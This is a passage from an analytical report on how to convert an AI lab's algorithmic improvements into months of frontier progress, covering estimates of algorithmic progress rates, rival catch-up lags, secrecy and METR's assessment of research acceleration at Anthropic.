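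Frequent measurement also shortens the extrapolation. In Davidson's example, the company extends its old scaling curve by a factor of ten, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate by a factor of more than 100,000.

However, adding up yearly measurements can miss later growth in an old technique's value. Davidson gives another invented example, in which a mixture-of-experts design is worth 1.1x at 10^20 FLOP and 4x at 10^25. A lab that measured the design only when adopting it at the smaller scale would record 0.8 months of progress, but removing it at the larger scale would set the lab back 11.8 months. To measure what an older technique is worth at the frontier, a lab has to test removing it at today's scale.

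A multiplier is still usable for one lab over a year or two, provided the lab states the scale, the methods it compared and the test it used. It does not give a stable ranking of every lab's contribution since 2017. Measuring more often does not correct for distillation or for data chosen to suit a benchmark. To address those problems, the lab would need to disclose where its training data came from and report results on tasks it did not train for.

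Davidson guesses that AI companies already compare their methods every few months. Unlike outsiders, the companies have the scaling curves this requires. Davidson wants them to publish the results at both scales, and Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also discusses the case for publishing such data.

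## How uncertain growth rates change the number of months

Until companies publish such measurements, outsiders can estimate a lab's contribution from the whole field's rate of algorithmic progress, R. They assume that the lab supplied some share of that progress and use compute growth, G, to convert the share into months. The result is uncertain because estimates of R range from barely above 1x to hundreds of x per year, and nobody has measured any lab's share.

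### The historical estimate and its main weakness

Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predict standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which a model's loss falls as it gets more parameters (N) and more training tokens (D). They then let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

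N_eff = N × e^(a × years)

D_eff = D × e^(b × years)

Here a and b are constant rates of improvement. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a and b add up to ln R, the growth rate of effective compute from better methods. At the fitted rates, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). R is therefore 2.7x per year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.4x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives nearly the same range, 2x to 6x.

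This is a historical figure. The data end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, so they miss reasoning models altogether.

The formula also has no term for the lab, so all models from the same date get the same efficiency. This excludes the differences between labs that a lab multiplier measures. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that under this assumption Anthropic could not have better algorithms than xAI in the same year. Whitfill's main concern is that the assumption also biases R for the field as a whole.

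A simplified version, in which only the amount of data matters, shows how:

ln(loss) = constant − β × ln D − β_year × years − β × ε

β is the benefit of more data, β_year is the yearly benefit of better methods, and ε is a lab's advantage over the average methods of its time. The growth rate of efficiency is β_year / β. Ho and colleagues' regression leaves out ε. That would do no harm if a lab's advantage had nothing to do with how much data it used, but labs choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

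If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes part of the benefit of their methods to data, so its β is too high and its R too low. If labs with better methods use less data, β is too low and R too high. Whitfill finds both cases plausible. Strong engineering teams may be good at both gathering data and designing algorithms. But if Anthropic could beat xAI with a modest amount of data, it would have little reason to use more.

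Whitfill simulated both cases with a true growth rate of 45% a year, or an R of 1.57x. The regression estimated 16.5% (1.18x) when the correlation between a lab's advantage and its data was 0.5, and 93% (2.53x) when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

There is some evidence that the historical estimate is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. If β is nine times too small, the growth rate is nine times too large. The correction applies to ln R, not to R itself. The logarithm of 2.7 is 0.99, a ninth of that is 0.11, and e^0.11 gives an R of 1.12x a year. (Dividing 2.7 by nine would give 0.3x, which would mean that methods were getting worse.)

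Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. Still, Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in an Epoch AI newsletter. Mertens and colleagues, whose regression does allow for differences between developers, found shared progress of about 3.5x a year. That makes 1.12x look too low, although their regression has its own data problems.

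### Estimates from newer models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of this bias. It combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, and then relates the score to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The parameter k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of a model's methods. Ho and colleagues measured k within three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family with the same methods but different amounts of compute, so differences between labs cannot distort k. They then calculated b for every other model. Among models at the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, R is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

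The least reliable input is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives an R of 4x, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. The full range for R is 1x to 50x. R also depends on which models one follows. Following the models with the most efficient methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives a central estimate of 9x.

Results from the same study hint that R has risen. Frontier capability grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 units a year afterwards. Dividing these rates by k gives annual growth in the natural log of effective compute of 2.10 and 4.10. Subtracting ln 4.1 for compute growth and exponentiating gives an R of about 2x before the change and 15x after it. This rough calculation assumes that k and G stayed the same. That assumption is weaker for reasoning models, which also use more compute to answer questions. Still, the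 result is a good reason to question whether the 2012–2023 rate applies to Anthropic's work in 2025 and 2026.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a different measure of capability, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, as estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The paper estimates an R of about 3.5x from the growth of this horizon and its relation to compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

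### Catching up is faster than moving the frontier

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers catch up with an earlier frontier. An analyst picks a score, finds the first model to reach it, and tracks how much less compute later models need to match it. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median reduction in compute across score levels is 16x a year, which Epoch AI lists as Scher's estimate. A weighted average of the same trends gives about 60x a year.

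Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a follower knows that the result is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the output of existing models. None of this helps a lab that is trying to surpass the best model, so a catch-up rate of 60x shouldn't be used to estimate how far a lab moved the frontier.

The method can also make a difference between two labs look like progress over time. Anson Ho gives an extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed about equally well, but GPT-5 used about 5x less training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. A more natural explanation is that OpenAI already had more efficient methods than xAI.

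### What to make of the range

In a February 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found that the error bars of published estimates range from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. Ho says this guess might change from day to day.

Ho still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, because different approaches and individual comparisons support it. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which suggests an R of 2x to 5x. Post-training would add to this. Anthropic has informally estimated efficiency gains from post-training at 3x a year, without giving its reasoning. Multiplying that by about 3x for pretraining would give about 9x, close to Ho's guess. One reason for a lower estimate is that developers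 increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than general ability.

Lifland (2025), in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, started with about 4x and raised it to 6.3x to allow for methods that help more in larger training runs. The notes also report that successive versions of Alibaba's Qwen improved in efficiency by 3x to 10x a year on two tests of general knowledge and science, and by more than 10x in mathematics and coding. A lab that specialises in coding could therefore look more or less inventive depending on which test's R it is compared with.

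Tadepalli pooled four estimates in October 2026 and got a much lower rate, equivalent to 2.5x a year. Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate of how quickly the compute needed to run a model, rather than train it, falls. Another estimate covers only gains that don't depend on scale, and puts them at 1.09x a year. The pooled rate suits Tadepalli's question of how much research a fixed stock of chips could do, but it is less suitable for measuring progress in training.

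| Estimate | What it covers | R per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 1.8x–6.4x |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5x | 2x–40x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models | 6x | 1x–50x |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most efficient models | 9x | 3x–40x |
| Lifland | Overall judgement, 2025 | 6.3x | not given |
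| Epoch AI (Anson Ho) | Overall judgement, 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x |
| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running models | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

Agreement between estimates can also be misleading, because they may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources put the halving time at six to eight months. But one measured pretraining compute, another inferred efficiency from the prices of running open models, and the third was Amodei's guess, which includes better hardware.

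A value between 3x and 10x seems reasonable for 2025 and 2026, and Ho's interval of 2x to 50x is a guide to how wrong it could be.

### Compute growth

Researchers know G much better than R. Epoch AI's latest estimate of G for frontier language models, on a page updated in November 2026, is 5x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x.

Using a growth rate of 5x per year instead of 4.1x reduces every estimate in months by 12%, so a method worth 2x compute equals 5.2 months of progress instead of 5.9. Across the interval from 4x to 6x per year, the same method is worth between 6.0 and 4.6 months. Most other inputs to the calculation are far less certain than the growth rate.

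The long-run average may not describe the past two years. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch AI observed that the training compute of the best models had grown more slowly than one might have expected a year earlier, because labs got large returns from post-training, which was then a small part of training compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. These rates can't simply replace G, because they are in dollars and companies also buy compute for things other than training.

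If compute growth slows, the same multiplier converts to more months. Lifland expects growth to fall from 4.5x a year to 1.55x between 2028 and 2031. A method equivalent to doubling training compute would then count as 19 months of progress instead of 5.5, because the industry would need longer to get the same benefit from additional compute, even though the method itself had not improved.

### From a lab's share to months

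Let s be the share of a year's algorithmic progress that one lab supplied. Because multipliers multiply, the share has to apply to their logarithms. The lab contributes s × ln R, so its multiplier is

M = R^s

Putting this into the usual conversion gives

months = 12 × s × ln R / ln G

If R is 10x and a lab supplied 15% of the progress, its multiplier is 10^0.15, or 1.41x. At G = 4.1, that multiplier equals 12 × 0.15 × ln(10) / ln(4.1), or 2.9 months. Multiplying 10 by 0.15 would instead give 1.5x, and seven labs with roughly equal shares would then appear to have produced a combined gain of 1.5^7, or 17x, instead of 10x.

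With the share fixed at 15%, the number of months still varies more than fivefold across Ho's interval, from 0.9 at an R of 2x to 5.0 at an R of 50x.

### Two ways to count a month

Dividing by ln G compares the lab with an industry that gets more compute each year but never improves its methods. In reality, capability advances through both at once. Whitfill and colleagues express this for METR's time horizon:

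yearly growth of time horizon = h × (ln G + ln R)

Here h is the percentage increase in time horizon from 1% more training compute. A lab that multiplies effective compute by M raises the logarithm of the time horizon by h × ln M. Dividing this by the yearly growth cancels h, which leaves

months = 12 × ln M / (ln G + ln R)

For a lab with share s, this becomes

months = 12 × s × ln R / (ln G + ln R)

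At G = 4.1 and s = 15%, the two divisors give these results:

| R per year | Lab's multiplier | Months, dividing by ln G | Months, dividing by ln G + ln R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.11x | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3x | 1.18x | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10x | 1.41x | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 50x | 1.80x | 5.0 | 1.3 |

The range narrows because R now appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Faster algorithmic progress increases the lab's contribution, but it also increases how much progress the industry makes in an ordinary month. However high R is, the result can't exceed 12 × s, or 1.8 months, because a lab that supplied 15% of the improvement in methods can't account for more than 15% of the year's progress.

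The fraction ln R / (ln G + ln R) is the share of progress that comes from better methods and data rather than more compute. Tadepalli uses 46% for this share, with a range of 31% to 71%, based on work by Whitfill and colleagues. Lifland estimates 55%. With Tadepalli's figures, a lab with s = 15% advanced the frontier by 0.8 months, with a range of 0.6 to 1.3 months.

The narrowing has a limit at the low end. If Whitfill's factor of nine were right and R were only 1.12x, both divisors would give about 0.1 months, or four days.

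Dividing by ln G gives the time compute growth alone would take to make up for the lab's methods. Dividing by ln G + ln R gives how much later the frontier would have reached the same capability if the lab's contribution had been missing for a year and progress had then continued at its normal pace. People who ask whether a company sped up AI usually want to know this delay. The 5.9 months for a 2x method therefore overstates this delay, which would be 3.3 months with an R of 3x and 2.2 months with an R of 10x.

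*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency to get a single rate, which it conservatively puts at 10x a year. At that rate, a method equivalent to doubling training compute is worth 3.6 months of progress. At Redwood Research's figure of about 15x a year, it would be worth 3.1 months.

The combined divisor, ln G + ln R, reduces uncertainty only when the lab's multiplier itself comes from R. When someone has measured the multiplier directly, as with Muon, dividing by ln G requires no estimate of R, and a 2x method is always worth 5.9 months at G = 4.1. Dividing by ln G + ln R makes the result depend on the uncertain R, and the same method's value falls from 4.0 months to 1.6 as R goes from 2x to 50x.

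R may also depend on G. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, labs find better methods by running experiments, so algorithmic progress slows when compute growth slows. Under Lifland's forecast of 1.55x compute growth, a 2x method would be worth 5.4 months of overall progress if R stayed at 3x. If ln R fell in proportion to ln G, R would drop to about 1.4x and the method would be worth 10.7 months. Compute for experiments is the model's only input to research. If researchers' own work also matters and keeps growing, R would fall less.

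### The unknown share

With the combined divisor, the largest uncertainty is the lab's share. These are the months for different shares at G = 4.1:

| Lab's share (s) | R = 2x | R = 3x | R = 10x | R = 50x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 15% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 4.4 |

Raising R from 2x to 50x roughly doubles the result, while raising the share from 5% to 50% multiplies it by ten.

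Nobody has measured s for any lab. The 15% is only an illustration, roughly each lab's share if seven labs contributed equally. Counts of inventions can't measure s because they weight every invention equally. Developer effects can't either, because they measure a lab's lead rather than its contribution.

The shares of all labs don't have to add up to 100%, because universities contribute some of the progress and part of measured R may come from old inventions that become more valuable as compute grows. If old inventions accounted for half of ln R, a lab responsible for 15% of the new work would have supplied only 7.5% of the total, and its months of progress would be halved.

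How long the lab is absent also matters more when its share is large. The combined divisor applies if the lab is back at work while the industry makes up the lost ground at its normal speed. If the lab had never existed, the others would catch up without it, and the divisor would be ln G + (1 − s) × ln R. With an R of 10x, this raises the result from 1.1 to 1.2 months per year of the lab's work for a share of 15%, and from 3.7 to 5.4 months for a share of 50%.

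A lab that measured its own multiplier would not need to guess s. Suppose its new methods over a year were worth 1.41x. That would be 15% of the field's progress and a delay of 1.1 months if R is 10x, or 31% and 1.6 months if R is 3x. The two delays differ proportionally much less than the two values of R.

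## Whether rival labs would have found the same methods

Those delay estimates hold only if other labs would not have found the missing methods themselves. A multiplier measures the size of an innovation, but the lab's effect on the frontier also depends on how soon rivals would have found an equivalent. A 10x method that a rival would have found within weeks can matter less than a 1.2x method that nobody else would have found for years.

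### The rival-lag model

Suppose a frontier lab finds a 2x method today, equal to 5.9 months of compute growth. Without the lab, rivals would have an equivalent method in four months, so the rival lag, L, is 4 months.

Suppose compute growth alone would deliver a second capability in month 8. The lab's method delivers it 5.9 months sooner, in month 2.1. Without the lab, the industry uses its old methods until month 4, when rivals get the method and jump to the level that compute growth alone would have reached in month 9.9. That is above the level the capability requires, so it arrives in month 4, and the lab's effect is 4 − 2.1, or 1.9 months.

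A capability that would arrive in month 24 without the method arrives in month 18.1 whether or not the lab discovers the method, because rivals have it long before then.

If m is the method's value in months and T is the month in which compute growth alone would deliver the capability, the arrival dates are

with the lab = max(0, T − m)

without the lab = T if T ≤ L, otherwise max(L, T − m)

The lab's effect is the difference. For a 2x method:

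| Capability due in month | Arrives with the lab | Arrives without it (L = 4) | Effect (L = 4) | Effect (L = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 12 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 15 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 0 | 0 |

A method brings a capability forward by at most m, the months of progress it converts to, or L, the months rivals are behind, whichever is smaller. A 10x method converts to 19.6 months, but if rivals are four months behind, it brings no capability forward by more than four months. It still affects more capabilities than a 2x method, including some that were almost two years away.

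One innovation therefore hardly changes when much more capable systems arrive, but a lab that keeps innovating can make them arrive earlier. Suppose it finds a 2x method every year and rivals would have found each one four months later. For four months of every year, the frontier is 5.9 months of compute growth ahead of where it would have been without the lab. Over the year, the frontier advances by 12 + 5.9, or 17.9, months of compute growth. On average, capabilities arrive 5.9 × 4 / 17.9, or 1.3, months earlier, however distant they are.

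The model assumes that compute grows steadily, that labs can use a method immediately, and that the inventor is already at the frontier. If every lab instead needs three months to train a model with the new method, the whole pattern moves three months later but keeps its shape. Treating compute growth as the only other source of progress is a more serious simplification. If the rest of the field's methods improve 3x a year, a 2x method is worth only 3.3 months. A capability due in month 8 then arrives in month 4.7 with or without the lab.

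### Copying and independent discovery

Historical cases mostly show how quickly rivals catch up with a lab that has already succeeded. To estimate a lab's effect, we need to know how long rivals would have taken to find the method on their own. The observed lag is usually shorter than that, because followers already know that the method works.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, within seven months. DeepMind had not yet published the details, but the team knew the broad outline of the design. Its version, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold may have used only about half as much training compute, which could explain part of the difference. Epoch AI's author still guesses that AlphaFold 2 was more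 compute-efficient overall, which would mean that the academics' method was good but not equivalent.

The best-known case among language models is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, released in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly 10x the pretraining compute to match o1 on tests of science and mathematics. Several labs released their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after o1 and used about a tenth of o1's training compute, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the o1 figure.

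The lag looks much longer if we count from the start of OpenAI's work. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, on Redwood Research's blog, Buck notes that the project behind o1 existed by November 2023. R1 came 14 months later. Suppose compute growth alone would have delivered some capability in month 24, and a 10x method brings it forward to month 4.4. If rivals lag by 14 months, OpenAI's work makes the capability arrive 9.6 months sooner, but if they lag by four months, it makes no difference.

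Fourteen months could be too long, because an early research project isn't yet a usable model, or too short, because DeepSeek had seen o1 before it finished R1. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the method. Epoch AI's newsletter repeats a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt it within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If both stories are true, at least one rival had the skill to build a reasoning model and mainly lacked evidence that it was worth the effort. Without OpenAI, that evidence might have taken much longer to appear.

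*Model capabilities and four minute mile*, a blog post by sriramk, compares the closeness of frontier models to what happened in running. Nobody ran a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister in 1954, and then five more people did so within two years. The post also attributes the closeness to intense competition, a similar pool of ideas, and similar access to money and compute. Release dates look the same whether labs all draw on the same ideas or wait until somebody proves that an idea works. In the first case, removing whichever lab came first changes little, but in the second it could delay all the others.

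The Chinchilla rule is a clearer case of independent discovery. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before DeepMind published it. DeepMind's discovery therefore probably advanced the frontier by much less than Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies. Publishing the rule still helped everyone who didn't already know it.

A case from 2026 also suggests parallel progress. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both models' hacking skills, and Willison (2026) reports that it found them comparable at finding security vulnerabilities. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute concluded the recent gains were not limited to one model family. Training a large model takes months, so OpenAI almost certainly did not reach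 this level by copying Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic kept some of its lead. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before. These tests don't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, so OpenAI may have reached a similar level in a different way.

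### How far behind followers are

More systematic figures come from comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models. The usual method is to take an open model's score and count back to when a closed model first reached it.

Epoch AI originally found an average gap of three months on its capabilities index. It puts the gap since January 2026 at four months, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as slightly wider than in October 2025. Some skills take longer to spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in hacking and about seven months on a visual test about assembling IKEA furniture.

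*How far behind are open models* covers 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, probably because developers can train for tests whose questions they have seen. Public tests may therefore make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

Counting backwards also leaves out how long the follower still needs to reach today's frontier. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a broad index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By the time GLM-5.2 reached 51, the best closed model scored 60, and nobody could yet know when an open model would reach that score.

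These gaps are only rough guides to L. Open developers usually have less compute, so their models would trail even with identical methods. But Buck points out that these developers probably relied heavily on distillation, so their methods may be further behind than their models. Also, a leading lab's closest rivals are other closed labs, which may be only weeks behind.

Even a constant gap does not show how quickly a particular method spreads. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, models a follower that starts six months behind the leader. The follower does its own research and also closes a fraction δ of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader. In a simplified version, with the gap in months, the leader's own research gains v months on the follower's every month:

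monthly change in gap = v − δ × gap

The gap stops changing when it equals v / δ. Epoch AI's four-month gap therefore fits both a v of 0.4 with a δ of 10% and a v of 0.2 with a δ of 5%. But if the leader then makes an unexpected discovery, half of the extra lead disappears in about seven months when δ is 10%, and in about 14 months when δ is 5%.

Epoch AI doubts that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by copying alone. Even if these labs understood a new method on the day of its release, they would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leaders kept improving. The smaller labs also have to find out what works. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not replaced their own research.

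Copying also helps the leading labs, which read smaller labs' papers and hire their researchers. The newsletter cites an economic study that found a 10% increase in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's market value by 2–3%. That is a sizeable benefit, but hardly comparable to the benefit of ten times more compute.

This is good evidence that poorer labs will struggle to reach the frontier by copying. It is weaker evidence about L for a company such as Anthropic, whose strongest rivals have plenty of compute.

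### Publication, leaks and secrecy

Publication matters most when the inventor is not at the frontier. Suppose a lab with half the leader's training compute finds a 2x method. If it keeps the method secret, its next model only matches the leader's, and the frontier does not move. If it publishes, the leader can use the method too, and the frontier advances by 5.9 months. DeepSeek itself benefited from publication, since most of the innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3 came from other organisations.

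Publishing by a lab already at the frontier does not immediately improve the best model. It shortens the lab's lead, and therefore the developer effect, but also gives rivals a better starting point for their own discoveries.

Methods can also spread without publication. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, asked 20 experts how outsiders might obtain an AI developer's methods. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much in casual conversation or conference talks. Even valuable ideas can be easy to leak, and the Transformer's attention mechanism is so compact that an overheard phone call could have revealed it.

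How easily a method leaks also depends on how many employees need to know it and whether outsiders can see its effects. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it reasoned before answering, but outsiders may see no sign of a subtle training trick. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the time an idea remains valuable its "shelf life", which depends partly on when somebody else discovers it. They say an advantage might last weeks or years, a range too wide to give a typical L.

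Situational Awareness' *Lock down the labs* takes a more extreme view, claiming that a spy could learn the labs' secrets at any San Francisco party. OpenAI's experience with o1 suggests that secrets don't spread that easily, or at least that rumours alone did not prompt rivals to build the same thing. Buck guesses that the information available inside an AI company is about as useful for AI safety as seeing 2.5 months into the future, but considers algorithms the least important part of that information.

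Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) finds that employers become more productive after hiring AI staff, and that the gains are larger when the staff come from companies with flat hierarchies and a habit of experimenting. These employers also obtained patents faster. The study covers companies in general, so it does not show how quickly a training method would pass from one leading AI lab to another.

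Some innovations may never spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists proprietary data, secret algorithms, and improvements that work only with one company's combination of models, hardware and surrounding software. L can still be short in such cases, because rivals could get the same benefit from a different method.

### Effects through competition and investment

A short rival lag supports a common defence of research that makes AI more capable, that others would soon have done it anyway. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) applies a version of this argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, argues that it became increasingly certain over time that somebody would develop it. Christiano "wildly" guesses that this work, together with early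 work on language models, brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Christiano's argument still holds if the effect is not zero. The rival-lag model measures how much sooner a lab's work makes things happen, which is the main effect of most work in science and engineering, according to a reply in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, calls this reasoning a "dangerous argument" and maintains that merely plausible reasons are not enough to justify advancing AI capabilities. The reasoning also requires confidence about what would have happened otherwise. One critic of Christiano notes that, when ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had its own RLHF system, and many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI.

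Compute multipliers and L cover only methods. An extra competitor can also attract new investment and push rivals to release their models sooner. Buck reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and thinks companies now release models faster largely because of competition. An earlier release brings in customers and investors and shows rivals what is possible, though it does not itself advance the frontier, because the model already exists.

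The same critic estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that people had underestimated language models and would have realized this anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. One commenter guessed in reply that this might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks.

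The conversion formula gives a similar result. If the extra investment raised the training compute of leading models by 2–5%, the gain would be

12 × ln 1.02 / ln 4.1 = 0.2 months

12 × ln 1.05 / ln 4.1 = 0.4 months

or about 5 to 13 days. The critic thought this money would do three to five times as much to speed up advanced AI as ordinary AI investment. Treating it as a 6–25% increase in compute gives 0.5 to 1.9 months. The upper figure equals the effect of the 2x method on the capability due in month 8.

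It is hard to know how much of the investment is additional. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026) that a single dominant lab would be a bigger concern than several. This suggests a second strong lab can attract money the first would not have received. But some of Anthropic's funding would surely have gone to OpenAI if Anthropic had not existed.

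A lab can also slow a rival down by taking its customers. If Anthropic wins customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI, OpenAI has less to spend on training. Axios relays a report that OpenAI's finance chief privately questioned whether the company could pay for future compute contracts if its revenue did not grow faster.

The effects of competition and investment may be larger than the effect of better methods, but there is no agreed way to measure them. A lab can train a model without one of its methods and see how much worse the model is, but nobody can rerun the past few years without one of the companies. An analyst can at most estimate the effect of a lab's methods and treat the effects of competition and investment as a separate, much less certain figure.

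## Anthropic's acceleration in 2025 and 2026 as a test case

In 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders an unusually close look at the progress of its methods. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI systems were speeding up the company's research, and it reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What METR saw and what it could publish

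METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff on the project, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The data Anthropic shared included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

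Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR it was removing confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them relied on redacted material. Readers can therefore check only part of METR's reasoning.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same index gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. From all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and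 October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar, though its public wording made it look lower. In an August report, the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of overall progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

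### Converting the faster pace into months

If Anthropic progresses at a times its old pace for a year, it makes 12 × a months of old progress in 12 months. Its lead over its earlier trend is therefore

months = 12 × (a − 1)

At 1.9 times the old pace, the lead is 10.8 months.

These are months of overall progress, from compute and methods together. To see what they imply about methods, suppose that capability rises in line with the logarithm of effective compute and that training compute kept growing at 4.1x a year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so the extra progress has to come from methods and data. The extra multiplier is then (G × R)^(a − 1), where R is the old rate of algorithmic progress:

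| Pace relative to the old trend (a) | Lead over own trend after a year, in months | Extra multiplier if R was 3x | Extra multiplier if R was 10x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (other labs' models included) | 4.8 | 2.7x | 4.4x |
| 1.5 (low end of the interval) | 6.0 | 3.5x | 6.4x |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 10.8 | 9.6x | 28x |
| 2.8 (high end of the interval) | 21.6 | 92x | 800x |

The main estimate requires Anthropic to have found methods worth 9.6x to 28x in one year, on top of its usual improvements. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that the invention of reasoning models was worth about 10x. A lab with much better research tools might make gains that large in a year, but their size is a reason to take the lower estimates seriously. The multipliers would also be too high if Anthropic's scores rose partly because it trained for the tests in its index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised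 this possibility about Claude Mythos Preview, and METR acknowledged that such overfitting could have inflated its own estimate.

### A lead over Anthropic's own past

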